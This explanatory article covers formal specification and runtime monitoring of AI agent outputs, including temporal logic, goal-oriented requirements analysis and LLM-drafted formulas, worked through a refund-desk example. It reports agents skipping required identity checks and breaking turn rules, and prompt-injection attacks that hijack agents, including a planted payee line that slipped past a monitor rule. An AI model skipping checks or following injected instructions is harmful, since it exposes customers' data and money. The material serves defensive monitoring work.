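# Formal specification of intended purpose for checking AI outputs against constraints

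## What it means to check an output against a stated purpose

Formal specification means writing a system's requirements in a language with exact rules of meaning, usually a form of mathematical logic, so that a machine can check the system's behaviour against them. Software engineers developed it for ordinary programs. In the 2020s researchers began to apply it to large language models and to *agents*, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling software tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a payment. A person or organisation gives such a system a purpose, part of that purpose is translated into logical formulas, and a program checks whether each output satisfies them. The output may be an answer, a program, a plan or an agent's whole sequence of actions.

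Suppose a shop's managers want an agent to settle refund requests under the shop's policy, whose one firm rule is to verify the customer's identity before paying. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a similar support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must first establish who the customer is, then find the order and the policy that covers the item, and check that the order qualifies before paying anything. If the order qualifies, the agent refunds exactly the authorised sum; if not, it escalates the case. Nothing in the simulation prevents the agent from skipping a check. The payment tool will refund an order even if the agent hasn't confirmed its eligibility, just as a real payments interface would.

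Agents can skip checks that their policy requires. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from τ-bench, a standard set of customer-service tests. The retail policy in τ-bench requires the agent to confirm the user's identity "by email or name+zip before proceeding with any task". A customer asked to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The agent fetched the order and disclosed its details without confirming who was asking, even though it was running under a guardrail designed to catch policy violations.

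### From purpose to verdict

Checking one refund against what the shop wants involves two pieces of writing, a requirement and a specification. The purpose is what the managers want the agent's work to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. A requirement states in ordinary language one condition the work must meet to serve that purpose, such as "verify identity before paying". A specification restates the requirement in a language that a machine can check. The verdict comes from comparing the specification with a record of what the agent did. Each step can lose some of what the managers wanted.

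People leave some of their requirements unstated and state others ambiguously. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader will expect 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number. Another will expect 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appears more than once. A language model will typically produce the first without a clarifying question. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap".

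Translating a requirement into a formal language can narrow or widen it without anyone noticing. Kamath and colleagues turn the τ-bench sentence into a rule that before any call to the tool that fetches order details, the agent must have called the tool that finds a user by email. The rule adds conditions that the sentence doesn't state: the lookup must have succeeded, the order must exist, and the user it found must own the order. The printed rule is also narrower than the policy, because it omits confirmation by name and zip code, which the policy allows, and applies to only one tool, while the policy covers "any task". Further rules could cover both omissions if someone notices them.

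The last loss is one of fact. A checker needs to know what happened, and the agent's final reply, the most convenient record, often does not show it. For example, an agent that refunds the right amount without checking eligibility sends the customer the same message as one that did check. Mohammadi tested how much this matters by planting single faults in correct runs. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of those four kinds, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs exactly as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

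The output to check is therefore usually a *trace*, a finite step-by-step record of what happened. Even a full trace of tool calls may not contain enough information to check every rule. The τ-bench policy also requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The agent's call shows where the money is about to go, but the original method may appear only in the order database, so Kamath and colleagues have their checker query it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, instead scored recorded customer-service conversations against the 37 policy rules that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that depend on the database, so a clean verdict covers only those 37 rules.

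### Verification and validation

Software engineers use the terms "verification" and "validation" for the two ways such a check can succeed or fail. Barry Boehm set them out in a 1984 article. As reproduced in UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), his definitions say that verification determines whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements from the previous phase, while validation evaluates whether the finished software complies with the software requirements. Both definitions compare a product with something already in writing. Boehm's informal version, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, is more fundamental. It frames validation as the question "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?"

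For AI outputs, verification means showing that an output satisfies a specification. Validation means showing that the specification, or the output itself, is what someone wanted. If the shop's formula accepts any successful identity check, the agent could verify Ana and then pay her for an order that belongs to Ben. This would pass verification because an identity check came before the payment, but no manager would accept the result. The ownership condition in Kamath and colleagues' rule covers this sort of case. The policy sentence does not contain that condition, so a person had to supply it by thinking about what the policy was for.

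An output can also pass a test of its result while violating the written rules. Xiao and colleagues examined conversations that had passed a benchmark's own test, which checks only the final state of the database. In 97% to 99% of the passing conversations by one model, Claude 3.7, the agent had written to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the written policies forbid. These are real violations, but judging how much they matter to a shop or an airline requires examining the rule itself, not just checking conversations against it.

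A machine can do verification alone, but validation needs someone who knows what the purpose was. Tests can show that code departs from its specification, but Lahiri points out that the specification itself has no "oracle", or independent source of right answers, except the user.

### A logic for traces

The refund rule is about order, so it needs a logic that can express order. The usual choice is linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. It starts from propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step of a trace. For the refund desk four will do:

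- *request*: the customer asks for a refund at this step;
- *verified*: an identity check succeeds at this step;
- *refund*: the agent pays at this step;
- *declined*: the agent turns the request down at this step.

In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, gave the definitions that later work on agents relies on. A formula is a proposition, or a combination of smaller formulas using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "next" (X) and "until" (U). "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are shorthand for combinations of "not" and "and". Number the steps of the trace from 0 to *last*. Then, at step *i*:

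- X φ ("next φ") is true if *i* is not the last step and φ is true at step *i* + 1;
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ is true at some step *j*, where *j* is *i* or later, and φ is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*;
- F φ ("eventually φ") is short for "true U φ" and means that φ is true at step *i* or at some later step;
- G φ ("always φ") is short for ¬F¬φ and means that φ is true at every step from *i* to the last.

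A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Exact definitions matter even here, because De Giacomo and Vardi's one-line explanation of "until" in plain English reverses the two formulas, and readers need the formal clause to tell which must hold first.

Because traces end, some formulas require less than they seem to. On an infinite trace, "always eventually φ", or G F φ, means that φ keeps recurring forever. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it is true exactly when φ holds at the last step. A manager who wrote "the case is always eventually closed" in this form would therefore check only whether the case is closed at the final step. The conditional form G(*request* → F *refund*) still means that a refund follows every request.

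Now take four short runs of the refund agent.

| Trace | F refund | ¬refund U verified | (¬refund U verified) ∨ G ¬refund | G(request → F(refund ∨ declined)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: request, verified, refund | true | true | true | true |
| B: request, refund, verified | true | false | false | true |
| C: request, declined | false | false | true | true |
| D: request, then the session ends | false | false | true | false |

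The formula ¬*refund* U *verified* is the obvious first attempt at "no refund until identity is verified", and it gives the result the shop wants on both traces. On trace A, *verified* is true at step 1, and step 0 contains no refund, so the formula is true. On trace B, *verified* first becomes true at step 2, so steps 0 and 1 must contain no refund. Step 1 is a refund, so the formula is false.

The attempt fails on Trace C, where the customer asks for a refund on a gift card, which the shop never refunds, and the agent politely declines. The agent paid no refund, so it cannot have paid one without verification. The formula is still false, because U requires its second half to come true at some step and nobody's identity was ever verified. Logicians call this operator *strong* until. The fix is to use *weak* until, written W, which *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear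 Temporal Logic* (2021) takes as a basic operator. φ W ψ means that φ holds either until ψ does or until the end of the trace. The table's fourth column expands ¬*refund* W *verified* into the equivalent "strong until, or no refund at all", which Trace C satisfies because it contains no refund.

The English sentence does not show which of the two readings its author meant. An example from Xiao and colleagues uses the strong reading. Its formula requires an approval to occur, forbids refunds before the approval, and caps the refund at $42. Under that formula, a session that ends in a justified refusal, with no approval, fails. That may be right for a workflow in which every case must reach an approver, but it is wrong for the shop.

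Xiao and colleagues distinguish violations that no continuation of the session can repair from those that a later step may still repair. Payment before verification cannot be repaired under either version of until. A session with no verification so far fails strong until, but an identity check at the next step would repair this. A monitor that blocks only irreparable violations will therefore block the same payments under either version. The two versions give different results only when the session ends and someone scores it, so a team could use the wrong one as a safeguard for months and discover the mistake only when it started counting failures.

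But the weak-until formula is also true of trace D, in which the agent receives a request and does nothing. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, meaning that the formula holds for a reason unrelated to what its author wrote it to express. Here it holds because no refund ever occurs. The table's last column adds the requirement that each request end in a refund or a refusal. Joining the formulas in the last two columns with "and" gives a specification that accepts A and C and rejects B and D.

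Weak until isn't right for every policy that contains the word "before", either. If declining a customer's request counts as a "task" in the τ-bench sentence, then the agent in trace C should have confirmed the customer's identity first. Strong until does reject trace C, but for the wrong reason, since it would accept the same run with an identity check added after the refusal. The correct formula would be ¬(*refund* ∨ *declined*) W *verified*, which forbids both refunding and declining until the check has succeeded.

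Another choice that is easy to miss is how much of a run each step in the log covers. Suppose each step covers one conversational turn, and the agent verifies and pays in a single turn. Both propositions are then true at the same step. Until, strong or weak, constrains only the steps before the one at which *verified* holds, so the run passes even if the agent paid before verifying. A stricter operator, *release*, would reject this run. *LeanLTL* (2025) defines it as requiring one formula to hold up to and including the step at which another becomes true, or forever if the other never does. Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each of the agent's actions its own step.

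Suppose the agent verifies a customer once and then pays two refunds. ¬*refund* W *verified* is true, because one verification lifts the ban for the rest of the session. If the shop wants a fresh check for each payment, it must add G(*refund* → X(¬*refund* W *verified*)), which reapplies the ban after every refund. But this formula also rejects trace A, the model run, because trace A ends with a refund and X is by definition false at the last step. Replacing X with *weak next*, which *LeanLTL* defines as true at the end of a trace, lets trace A pass and still rejects the double payment.

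*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) gives a similar example with a delivery robot. The user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no second pickup in between. A simpler formula, which requires only that some delivery follow each pickup, agrees with this on many runs. But it accepts the three-step trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", which the user rejects. Most people can tell whether a three-step run is acceptable, even though few can see how two temporal formulas differ.

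### Where the approach comes from

Classical program verification, which *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) traces to Floyd and Hoare, expressed a program's desired properties as logical formulas, in a separate language from the program, and used proof rules to derive them from the program text. These properties specified what output the program would end with for a given input. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) objected that this approach ignored operating systems and similar programs, for which halting is abnormal and there is no final result to judge. Pnueli proposed reasoning about behaviour over time through two main concepts: *invariance*, a property that holds throughout a run, and *eventuality*, the guarantee that one situation will follow whenever another arises, as when a system grants every request it receives. Runtime monitoring later used such formulas to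 check a single run as it unfolds, without proving anything about all possible runs. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads the trace and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. Proof rules can establish little about an AI agent's language model, but the agent's tool calls arrive one at a time, so a monitor can stop a bad one before it executes.

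### Why apply it to AI outputs now

Lahiri argues that AI produces code faster than people can review it, and that the errors are harder to spot because the code looks right and often passes a few tests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) provides figures for the first claim from a company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. Proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled and automated review took over some of the work human reviewers had done.

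The same data are somewhat reassuring about defects. Reversals of earlier changes rose more slowly than changes as a whole (1.4-fold against 1.8-fold per developer), which suggests that thin review is not letting through a large number of defects. Having another AI model do the review may not reduce the load, however. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) finds no support for the idea that developers who use AI for review have less trouble with the volume. Its interviews suggest that high volume may be what leads reviewers to turn to AI for help. Both studies concern code, so applying them to managers of refund desks is an extrapolation, though an agent that handles thousands of conversations does leave more transcripts than a manager will read.

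Formulas have also become easier to write. Verification tools have matured over decades, but they need specifications, and few organisations had staff who could write them. Language models can produce drafts. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection from Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. Kamath and colleagues found that leading models can translate plain-language policies into the team's rule language.

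A draft still has to be made into a faithful specification, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies specification as the bottleneck of the whole process. Xiao and colleagues therefore allow the model only to fill templates over a fixed vocabulary of checkable propositions. The system then translates each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can read what it will enforce.

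## Splitting a purpose into requirements and choosing a language for each

### Where people state a purpose

A user's request states the purpose of a single task, as with Lahiri's "remove duplicates", while an operator's policy covers every task the system handles. In τ-bench, the policy is the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation starts. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that this policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing any record. At a refund desk, the request and the policy can conflict, because the customer wants the money and the shop pays only when its policy allows. The requirements therefore come from the policy, and the request supplies the facts they apply to.

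The provider, the company that develops and markets the system, makes a third statement in its documentation, and EU law gives that statement legal weight. The European Commission's *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider means the system to have, along with the particular setting and conditions for that use. What counts is what the provider has stated in its instructions, its advertising and sales material, and its technical documentation. A later amendment, marked in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, changed the definition of "safety component" but not this one.

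So the vendor's sales brochure helps determine the legal purpose, regardless of what the shop that bought the system privately wants. A vendor might write only that its agent "handles retail refunds", which yields no rule about identity checks. The problem is worse for general-purpose systems, which the Act defines by their capability to serve a variety of purposes. Intended purpose is a concept typical of product safety law and, according to MLex's *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, is an awkward fit for such systems. For general-purpose systems, the operator's policy has to supply nearly everything a machine could check.

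### Goals to achieve, maintain or avoid

Policies mix aims, rules and background facts, and someone has to sort them. The best-known method is KAOS, which Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas published in 1993. It treats a purpose as a set of goals and splits each goal until a single party can take responsibility for every piece. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) gives two ways to find the first goals. One is to search the documents for phrases such as "objective" and "in order to". The other is to list the faults of the current system and negate them, so that "we sometimes refund the wrong person" becomes "never refund the wrong person".

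KAOS then classifies goals by the behaviour they demand over time. Write C for the condition that triggers a goal, T for its target and N for a new condition that ends the obligation. In the notation of the previous section, the main types are:

- *achieve*, G(C → F T): every refund request is eventually settled;
- *maintain*, G(C → (T W N)): a disputed order stays frozen until a manager releases it;
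- *avoid*, G(C → (¬T W N)): after a request, the agent pays nothing until it has verified the customer.

The choice of C affects which refunds are allowed. Unlike the earlier ¬*refund* W *verified*, the last formula restarts the ban at each request, so it rejects a refund to a customer who proved their identity before asking for it. An analyst who fills in the template has to decide whether the shop wants this restriction.

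Asking *why* a goal is needed identifies its parent goal, and asking *how* to achieve it identifies its subgoals. Van Lamsweerde illustrates this with a control system for San Francisco Bay Area trains. The analysis began with the goal that trains must not enter a closed gate. Asking why revealed the parent goal of keeping trains off a track switch set in the wrong position. That parent goal also requires the gate to be closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position, a subgoal that had been missing. Similarly, asking why the shop verifies identity leads to the ownership condition that Kamath and colleagues added.

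KAOS also has a library of splits that its developers have proved correct, and comparing a proposed split with the library can reveal a missing part. Suppose the goal is that every pending refund is eventually settled, and an analyst splits it into two parts: a manager eventually rules on each pending refund, and the agent settles any pending refund that has a ruling. Both parts can hold while the parent goal fails, for example if the session times out and the refund stops being pending before the manager's ruling arrives. The matching library pattern has a third part, G(*pending* → (*pending* W *settled*)), which requires the refund to stay pending until the agent settles it.

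Splitting stops when each goal can be the responsibility of a single party. If that party is the software, KAOS calls the goal a *requirement*. If it is a person, a device or another system, KAOS calls the goal an *assumption*, because the software cannot enforce it.

### False assumptions and obstacles

Zave and Jackson made the role of assumptions precise in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). In Zave's own summary, the environment is "the only thing" that matters when it comes to requirements. A requirement in this sense describes the world, for example that refunds reach only people who bought the goods. A specification describes what the machine does where it meets the world. Domain knowledge, K, connects the two, and the job is finished only when

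K, S ⊢ R,

which means that the requirement R can be proved from K and the specification S together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". van Lamsweerde states the same condition for goals and adds that the premises must not contradict each other, since contradictory premises imply anything at all.

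A refund agent can meet its specification and still fail its purpose. Suppose the specification, S, allows payment only after the customer has read back a code sent to the account's email address, and only for orders on that account. The domain knowledge, K, is that only the buyer can read mail at that address. Together, S and K imply R. Now a thief takes over Ana's mailbox and asks for her refund as a gift card. The thief reads back the correct code, the order is on Ana's account, and the agent pays. The result is trace A from the previous section, *request*, *verified*, *refund*, and no formula over those propositions can distinguish the thief from Ana. The shop could instead send every refund to the original card, which would remove the dependence on the mailbox but add the assumption that the card still belongs to the buyer.

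KAOS analysts look for such failures before anyone builds the system. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) defines an *obstacle* to a goal as a condition that, given the known facts of the domain, implies that the goal fails, and that is consistent with those facts, so it could really happen. Its example comes from a real aircraft incident. The goal was to have reverse thrust available whenever the plane was moving on the runway. The designers split this goal into an assumption that a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels and a requirement that the software enable reverse thrust when the wheels turn. On a wet runway a plane can aquaplane, sliding without its wheels turning, which leaves the pilot without reverse thrust even though the software meets its requirement.

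A list of obstacles is complete if ruling out all of them guarantees the goal. For the aircraft, van Lamsweerde and Letier list three: the wheels are not out, they are blocked, or the plane is aquaplaning. This list is complete only if the wheels always turn when none of these occurs, which is a claim about the domain. Similarly, an analyst can list obstacles for the mailbox, such as a stolen password, a shared family account and an address that the email company has reassigned, but cannot prove that the list is complete.

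van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from goals that already have one responsible party, because their obstacles are more specific, and searching exhaustively where safety or security is at stake. The team can then eliminate an obstacle, make it rarer or tolerate it. For the stolen mailbox, the shop could have staff check identity by phone, require a second factor such as a code from an app, or delay gift cards by a day so that Ana has time to object.

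Attackers can also deliberately make an assumption false, and Kekatos and colleagues measured how easily. They checked recorded runs of a banking agent against a rule that flags transfers to any payee who has not appeared earlier in the account data. The rule depended on the assumption that text formatted like account data came from the bank. When the researchers planted one line naming the attacker in that format, 94% of the 403 previously flagged runs passed. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if a lookup made by the agent itself had returned the name. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before with no extra false alarms. The new rule still depends on the lookup tool returning genuine data.

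### One rule in six languages

Once the requirements are separate, each can have its own language. Lahiri orders the options for programs by how much of the intended behaviour they specify. Tests specify the least, since they give the right answer only for particular inputs. *Code contracts* come next, and are conditions that a program checks as it runs. *Logical contracts* go further, because a verifier can prove that they hold for every possible input. *Domain-specific languages*, which are small languages for one kind of task, allow specifications complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from them. Lahiri's example is a system that turned the prose standards for 20 network formats into specifications and compiled them into provably correct parsers.

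Most specifications leave out more requirements than they appear to. For the reader who wants 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 to become 1, 3, 4, Lahiri writes a contract requiring that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs once in the input is in the result. This rules out keeping one copy of a repeated number, but the contract also accepts 4, 3, 1 and even 1, 3, 3, 4, because neither condition restricts the order of the result or repeats within it.

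For an agent, the choice of language also depends on whether a rule concerns data, the order of events, time or quantities. One rule can involve all four, as in *a refund of more than $100 needs a manager's approval for that order, given no more than 24 hours before payment*.

| Language | The rule, or as much of it as fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Order 17, $140, no approval: the agent must not pay | Every other case |
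| Precondition of the payment tool | amount ≤ 100 or approved(order) | The 24 hours, unless the system stores the time of approval |
| Rule for an SMT solver | amount > 100 → (approved ∧ 0 ≤ paid_at − approved_at ≤ 24) | The trace, from which another program must extract these values for the right order |
| Temporal logic (LTLf) | ¬*large_refund* W *approved* | Which order the manager approved, and when |
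| Metric first-order temporal logic | G ∀o ∀a ((refund(o, a) ∧ a > 100) → O≤24h approved(o)) | The meaning of free text, such as whether a message amounts to approval |
| Signal temporal logic | G(*uncovered* ≤ 100) | How to compute *uncovered*, the largest refund now being paid without a valid approval |

A *precondition* must hold before an operation starts, and a *postcondition* must hold after it ends. For a refund, a useful postcondition is that the order's refunded total has risen by exactly the amount paid out. Preconditions and postconditions suit an agent's tools well, since the code of a payment tool is fixed and a verifier can prove properties of it. But they apply only when the agent calls the tool, so they cannot require the agent to answer a request it has ignored.

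An *SMT solver* is a program that decides whether a set of formulas about numbers and other data can all be true together. It can check a single payment against the policy or search for one that violates it. If the payment tool requires approval only above $150, the solver can find a payment that the tool allows but the policy forbids, such as $120 with no approval.

The temporal formula expresses the sequence of events directly, but one approval for any order lifts the ban on all of them. A separate proposition for each order would fix this if all the orders were known in advance. A shop that keeps receiving new orders needs a language that can express "for every order".

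Metric first-order temporal logic provides that and time limits. In the table, ∀ means "for every", *o* stands for an order and *a* for an amount, and O≤24h φ means that φ was true at some step in the past 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues used an existing monitor, MonPoly, to check a similar rule about consent to data exports. The same export passed when the consent was 12 hours old and failed when it was 48 hours old.

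They had to write those logs themselves because none of the three public collections of agent runs they examined records the time of each step. Approvals are almost as rare. In AgentDojo, a test of whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, every run contains a single message from the user, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. Formulas that required approval before a risky action therefore banned risky actions in effect. They flagged 70% of the successful attacks and 29% of 123 harmless runs, and the researchers concede that a list of keywords would have flagged the same runs.

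The richer language did better where the record contained the data it needed. On the banking tasks, a ban on all transfers flagged 79% of successful attacks and 44% of harmless runs, while the rule about unknown payees flagged 70% and 24%. The 44% and 24% figures come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the payee rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the ban. It could not add any, because it only flags runs that the ban also flags.

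A more expressive logic does not help with rules about what a text means. In R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, most of the unsafe records involve problems such as bad advice or leaked private information. The approval formulas flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones.

Signal temporal logic applies to numbers that vary over time, such as a vehicle's speed. It suits the approval rule badly because a separate program must compute *uncovered*, which is the main part of the check. It is well suited to another of the shop's requirements, that whenever more than 50 requests are waiting, the queue falls below 20 within half an hour, written G(*queue* > 50 → F≤30min *queue* < 20). It can also measure by how much an output passes or fails.

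A sensible default is the simplest language that can state the rule using facts the system records. Van Lamsweerde describes a similar trade-off, in which more formal specifications allow more powerful reasoning but take more effort, and fewer people can read them. In KAOS the formal layer is optional, and analysts typically use it only for the critical parts of a system.

### Patterns and structured English

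People who use temporal logic rarely need to write formulas from scratch. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) provides a catalogue of eight patterns with ready-made formulas. Its opening example is the requirement that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there, which takes five nested "untils" to write in temporal logic. A user of the catalogue picks a pattern, such as *absence* (something never happens), *response* (one thing always follows another) or *precedence* (one thing always comes before another). The user also picks a *scope*, which is the part of the run where the pattern must hold, such as the whole run or the part after some event.

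Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources to see whether the catalogue covered what people write, and 511 of them (92%) matched a pattern. About 80% of the sample used response, absence or *universality* (something always holds), which correspond closely to the KAOS goals to achieve, avoid and maintain. Precedence, the pattern behind "verify before paying", accounted for only 26. The specifications came from engineers and students checking such things as hardware and communication protocols, and more than half came from the researchers' own circle, so a collection of company policies could look quite different.

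The patterns also settle details that a beginner would miss. With the refund propositions filled in, the precedence formula is

F *refund* → (¬*refund* U (*verified* ∧ ¬*refund*)).

Like ¬*refund* W *verified*, it accepts a polite refusal, but unlike that formula, it rejects a run whose only check falls in the same step as the payment. Requirements with scopes can also be satisfied vacuously. For example, "no refunds after a fraud alert" holds in every run whose log omits fraud alerts.

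Structured English lets authors write requirements without seeing any formulas. EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which Alistair Mavin and colleagues developed at Rolls-Royce, provides a few sentence templates built on keywords. "When" introduces a triggering event, "while" a continuing state, and "if … then" an unwanted situation. The refund policy might contain "When a customer requests a refund, the refund agent shall pay or decline it." The template forces the author to name the trigger and the responsible system, but the sentence has no exact meaning in logic and sets no deadline for the agent to act.

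FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, closes that gap. Its sentences have fixed fields for scope, condition, component, timing and response, as in "Upon request the refund_agent shall within 24 hours satisfy refund or declined". FRET automatically translates each sentence into a temporal formula. If the author leaves out the timing, FRET applies a default, so the sentence has an exact meaning even if the author didn't think about timing. The approval rule doesn't fit this form easily because it has to match each payment with the approval for the same order.

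### Preferences, conflicts and omissions

Some goals have no clear point at which the system has met them. van Lamsweerde calls these *soft goals*, in contrast to hard goals, which can be verified. "Treat customers courteously" is soft. Analysts use soft goals to choose among designs, marking how strongly each option helps or hurts them. A team can sort a policy's rules into hard and soft by asking whether a manager would reject an output for breaking that rule alone, however good the rest of it was. A manager would reject an output that pays a stranger, but not a reply that is slightly slow. A team can harden a preference by adding a threshold, such as a reply within five minutes, but a reply one second late then counts as a violation, and somebody should decide whether the shop intends that.

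Hard requirements can still conflict. Van Lamsweerde calls goals *divergent* if some circumstance makes it impossible to meet them all, but dropping any one would let the system meet the rest. Suppose the shop promises to pay every eligible refund within an hour and also requires approval above $100. The two rules conflict if an eligible request for $140 arrives at midnight, when no manager is at work. KAOS lets analysts attach priorities to goals for such cases. If the approval rule ranks higher, the promise becomes "within an hour of approval", and the specification should contain this revised promise so that the checker doesn't report the wait for approval as a violation.

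Any part of the purpose that has no formula belongs in a written record. Two criteria from van Lamsweerde can organise this record. A specification is complete for a set of goals if those goals follow from it and the known facts of the domain, and a requirement is relevant if the proof of at least one goal uses it. A goal without such a proof is an omission, and nobody can justify a formula that supports no goal. Each entry can hold the original sentence, the formula if there is one, and the assumptions behind it. It also needs what the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, following Zave and Jackson, calls a *designation*, an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the world. For *verified*, "the customer read back a code sent to the account's email address" is a better designation than "identity confirmed", because a reader can see at once how a thief might satisfy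 it.

The record should also name whoever is responsible for the goals that have no formula. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and compared the nine stages of professional practice with what researchers had formalised. Two stages had no formal specification in any of the works: putting a claim into checkable form, and correcting a verdict after publication. Fact-checking organisations make such corrections by hand, dozens of times a year, under a published policy.

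## Translating requirements into formulas with language models

Each requirement in the record now needs a formula, and a language model can draft one in seconds. A parser can immediately check whether the draft is well formed, but checking whether it has the intended meaning is much harder. Published success rates for capturing the intended meaning range from 28% to 98%.

Much of this work starts from nl2spec, a tool that Cosler, Hahn and colleagues presented in 2023. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes how the tool prompts a language model for a formula and a list that pairs each fragment of the input sentence with a fragment of the formula. Users can correct a wrong pair without rewriting the whole formula. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the original results on 36 difficult sentences,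 where OpenAI's Codex model got 44% right on its own and 86% after users made corrections. Codex has long been superseded, but later tools still try to achieve some of that gain without the user.

### From a sentence to a draft

Suppose the shop adds the rule "after a fraud alert, pay no refund until a manager clears the case". A good translation uses three propositions, *alert*, *refund* and *cleared*, and combines them as

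G(*alert* → (¬*refund* W *cleared*)).

The first step is to find the propositions. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) apply the principle that a translation should show as much logical structure as the target language can express. "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" should become ¬*p* ∧ ¬*q*, but several models turned the whole sentence into one proposition. If a model did that to the fraud rule, the formula would be a single symbol, and another program would have to do all the checking. Detailed instructions helped. On 144 sentences, the models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed and invented propositions, ranged from 25% to 79% with a minimal prompt and all exceeded 77% with a detailed one.

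The next step is to write the formula, and models do this better in a notation closer to what they have seen in training. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) have their model write structured English, such as "always, if alert, then not refund weakly until cleared". An ordinary parser then converts the keywords to symbols without introducing errors. Without this intermediate language, the share of formulas with the right meaning fell from 27.8% to 16.7%. Danso and colleagues got a similar benefit by having the model build each formula as a Python data structure, which raised their best score from about 65% with text prompts to 72%.

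### Forcing valid syntax

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *Constrained decoding* gives zero probability to any token that would break the grammar. After "¬*refund* W", for example, the model may name a proposition or open a bracket, but it cannot write "→". This is safer than asking a model to check its own syntax. Danso and colleagues asked models to sort 299 formulas into well formed and malformed, and even the best model misjudged at least 15% of them.

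Valid syntax does not bring the right meaning with it, as Andresel and colleagues found when they switched the parts of their tool on and off. They used 70 requirements with known formulas and a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B:

| Set-up | Valid syntax | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.7% | 68.5% |
| Grammar added to the prompt | 57.1% | 34.2% |
| Grammar in the prompt, constrained decoding | 97.1% | 50.0% |
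| The same, plus similar worked examples | 95.7% | 75.7% |
| Constrained decoding, examples and parser feedback, no grammar in the prompt | 97.1% | 78.6% |

Putting the grammar in the prompt made the results worse, and constrained decoding fixed the syntax but not the meaning. The worked examples made the largest difference. The tool picks them by comparing the new requirement with a stored collection of requirements and their formulas. Weaker models gained more from the combined techniques. Mistral-7B produced the right meaning for only 7% of the requirements with a plain prompt, but for 40% with all the techniques together.

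The gap between producing valid formulas and producing correct ones is widest in NeuroNL2LTL. Quansah and Bonnah trained a model with three billion parameters on about 180,000 pairs of requirements and formulas, and gave it a definition of every proposition. On held-out requirements, 93.7% of its outputs were valid formulas, but only 27.8% were logically equivalent to the reference. One stage of training rewarded the model for formulas that parse, can be true and are not always true. Without that stage, only 18.2% were equivalent, so the reward helped even though it did not depend on what the requirement meant.

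The same three checks filter the finished formulas. According to the study, they catch 28.4% of the wrong ones. Its other figures imply that they catch only about a fifth, since 86.2% of outputs pass all three checks but only 27.8% of all outputs are right. On either figure, most wrong formulas get through. A repair module fixes many of the outputs that fail, but only 18.4% of repaired formulas had the right meaning, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair.

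### Sampling several drafts and voting

Models vary from one attempt to the next, so asking several times raises the chance that a correct formula turns up. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* drafts is correct. If a model produces *n* drafts and *c* are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* drafts from *n*. With two correct drafts out of five, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@3 is already 0.9, because only one of the ten possible sets of three contains no correct draft.

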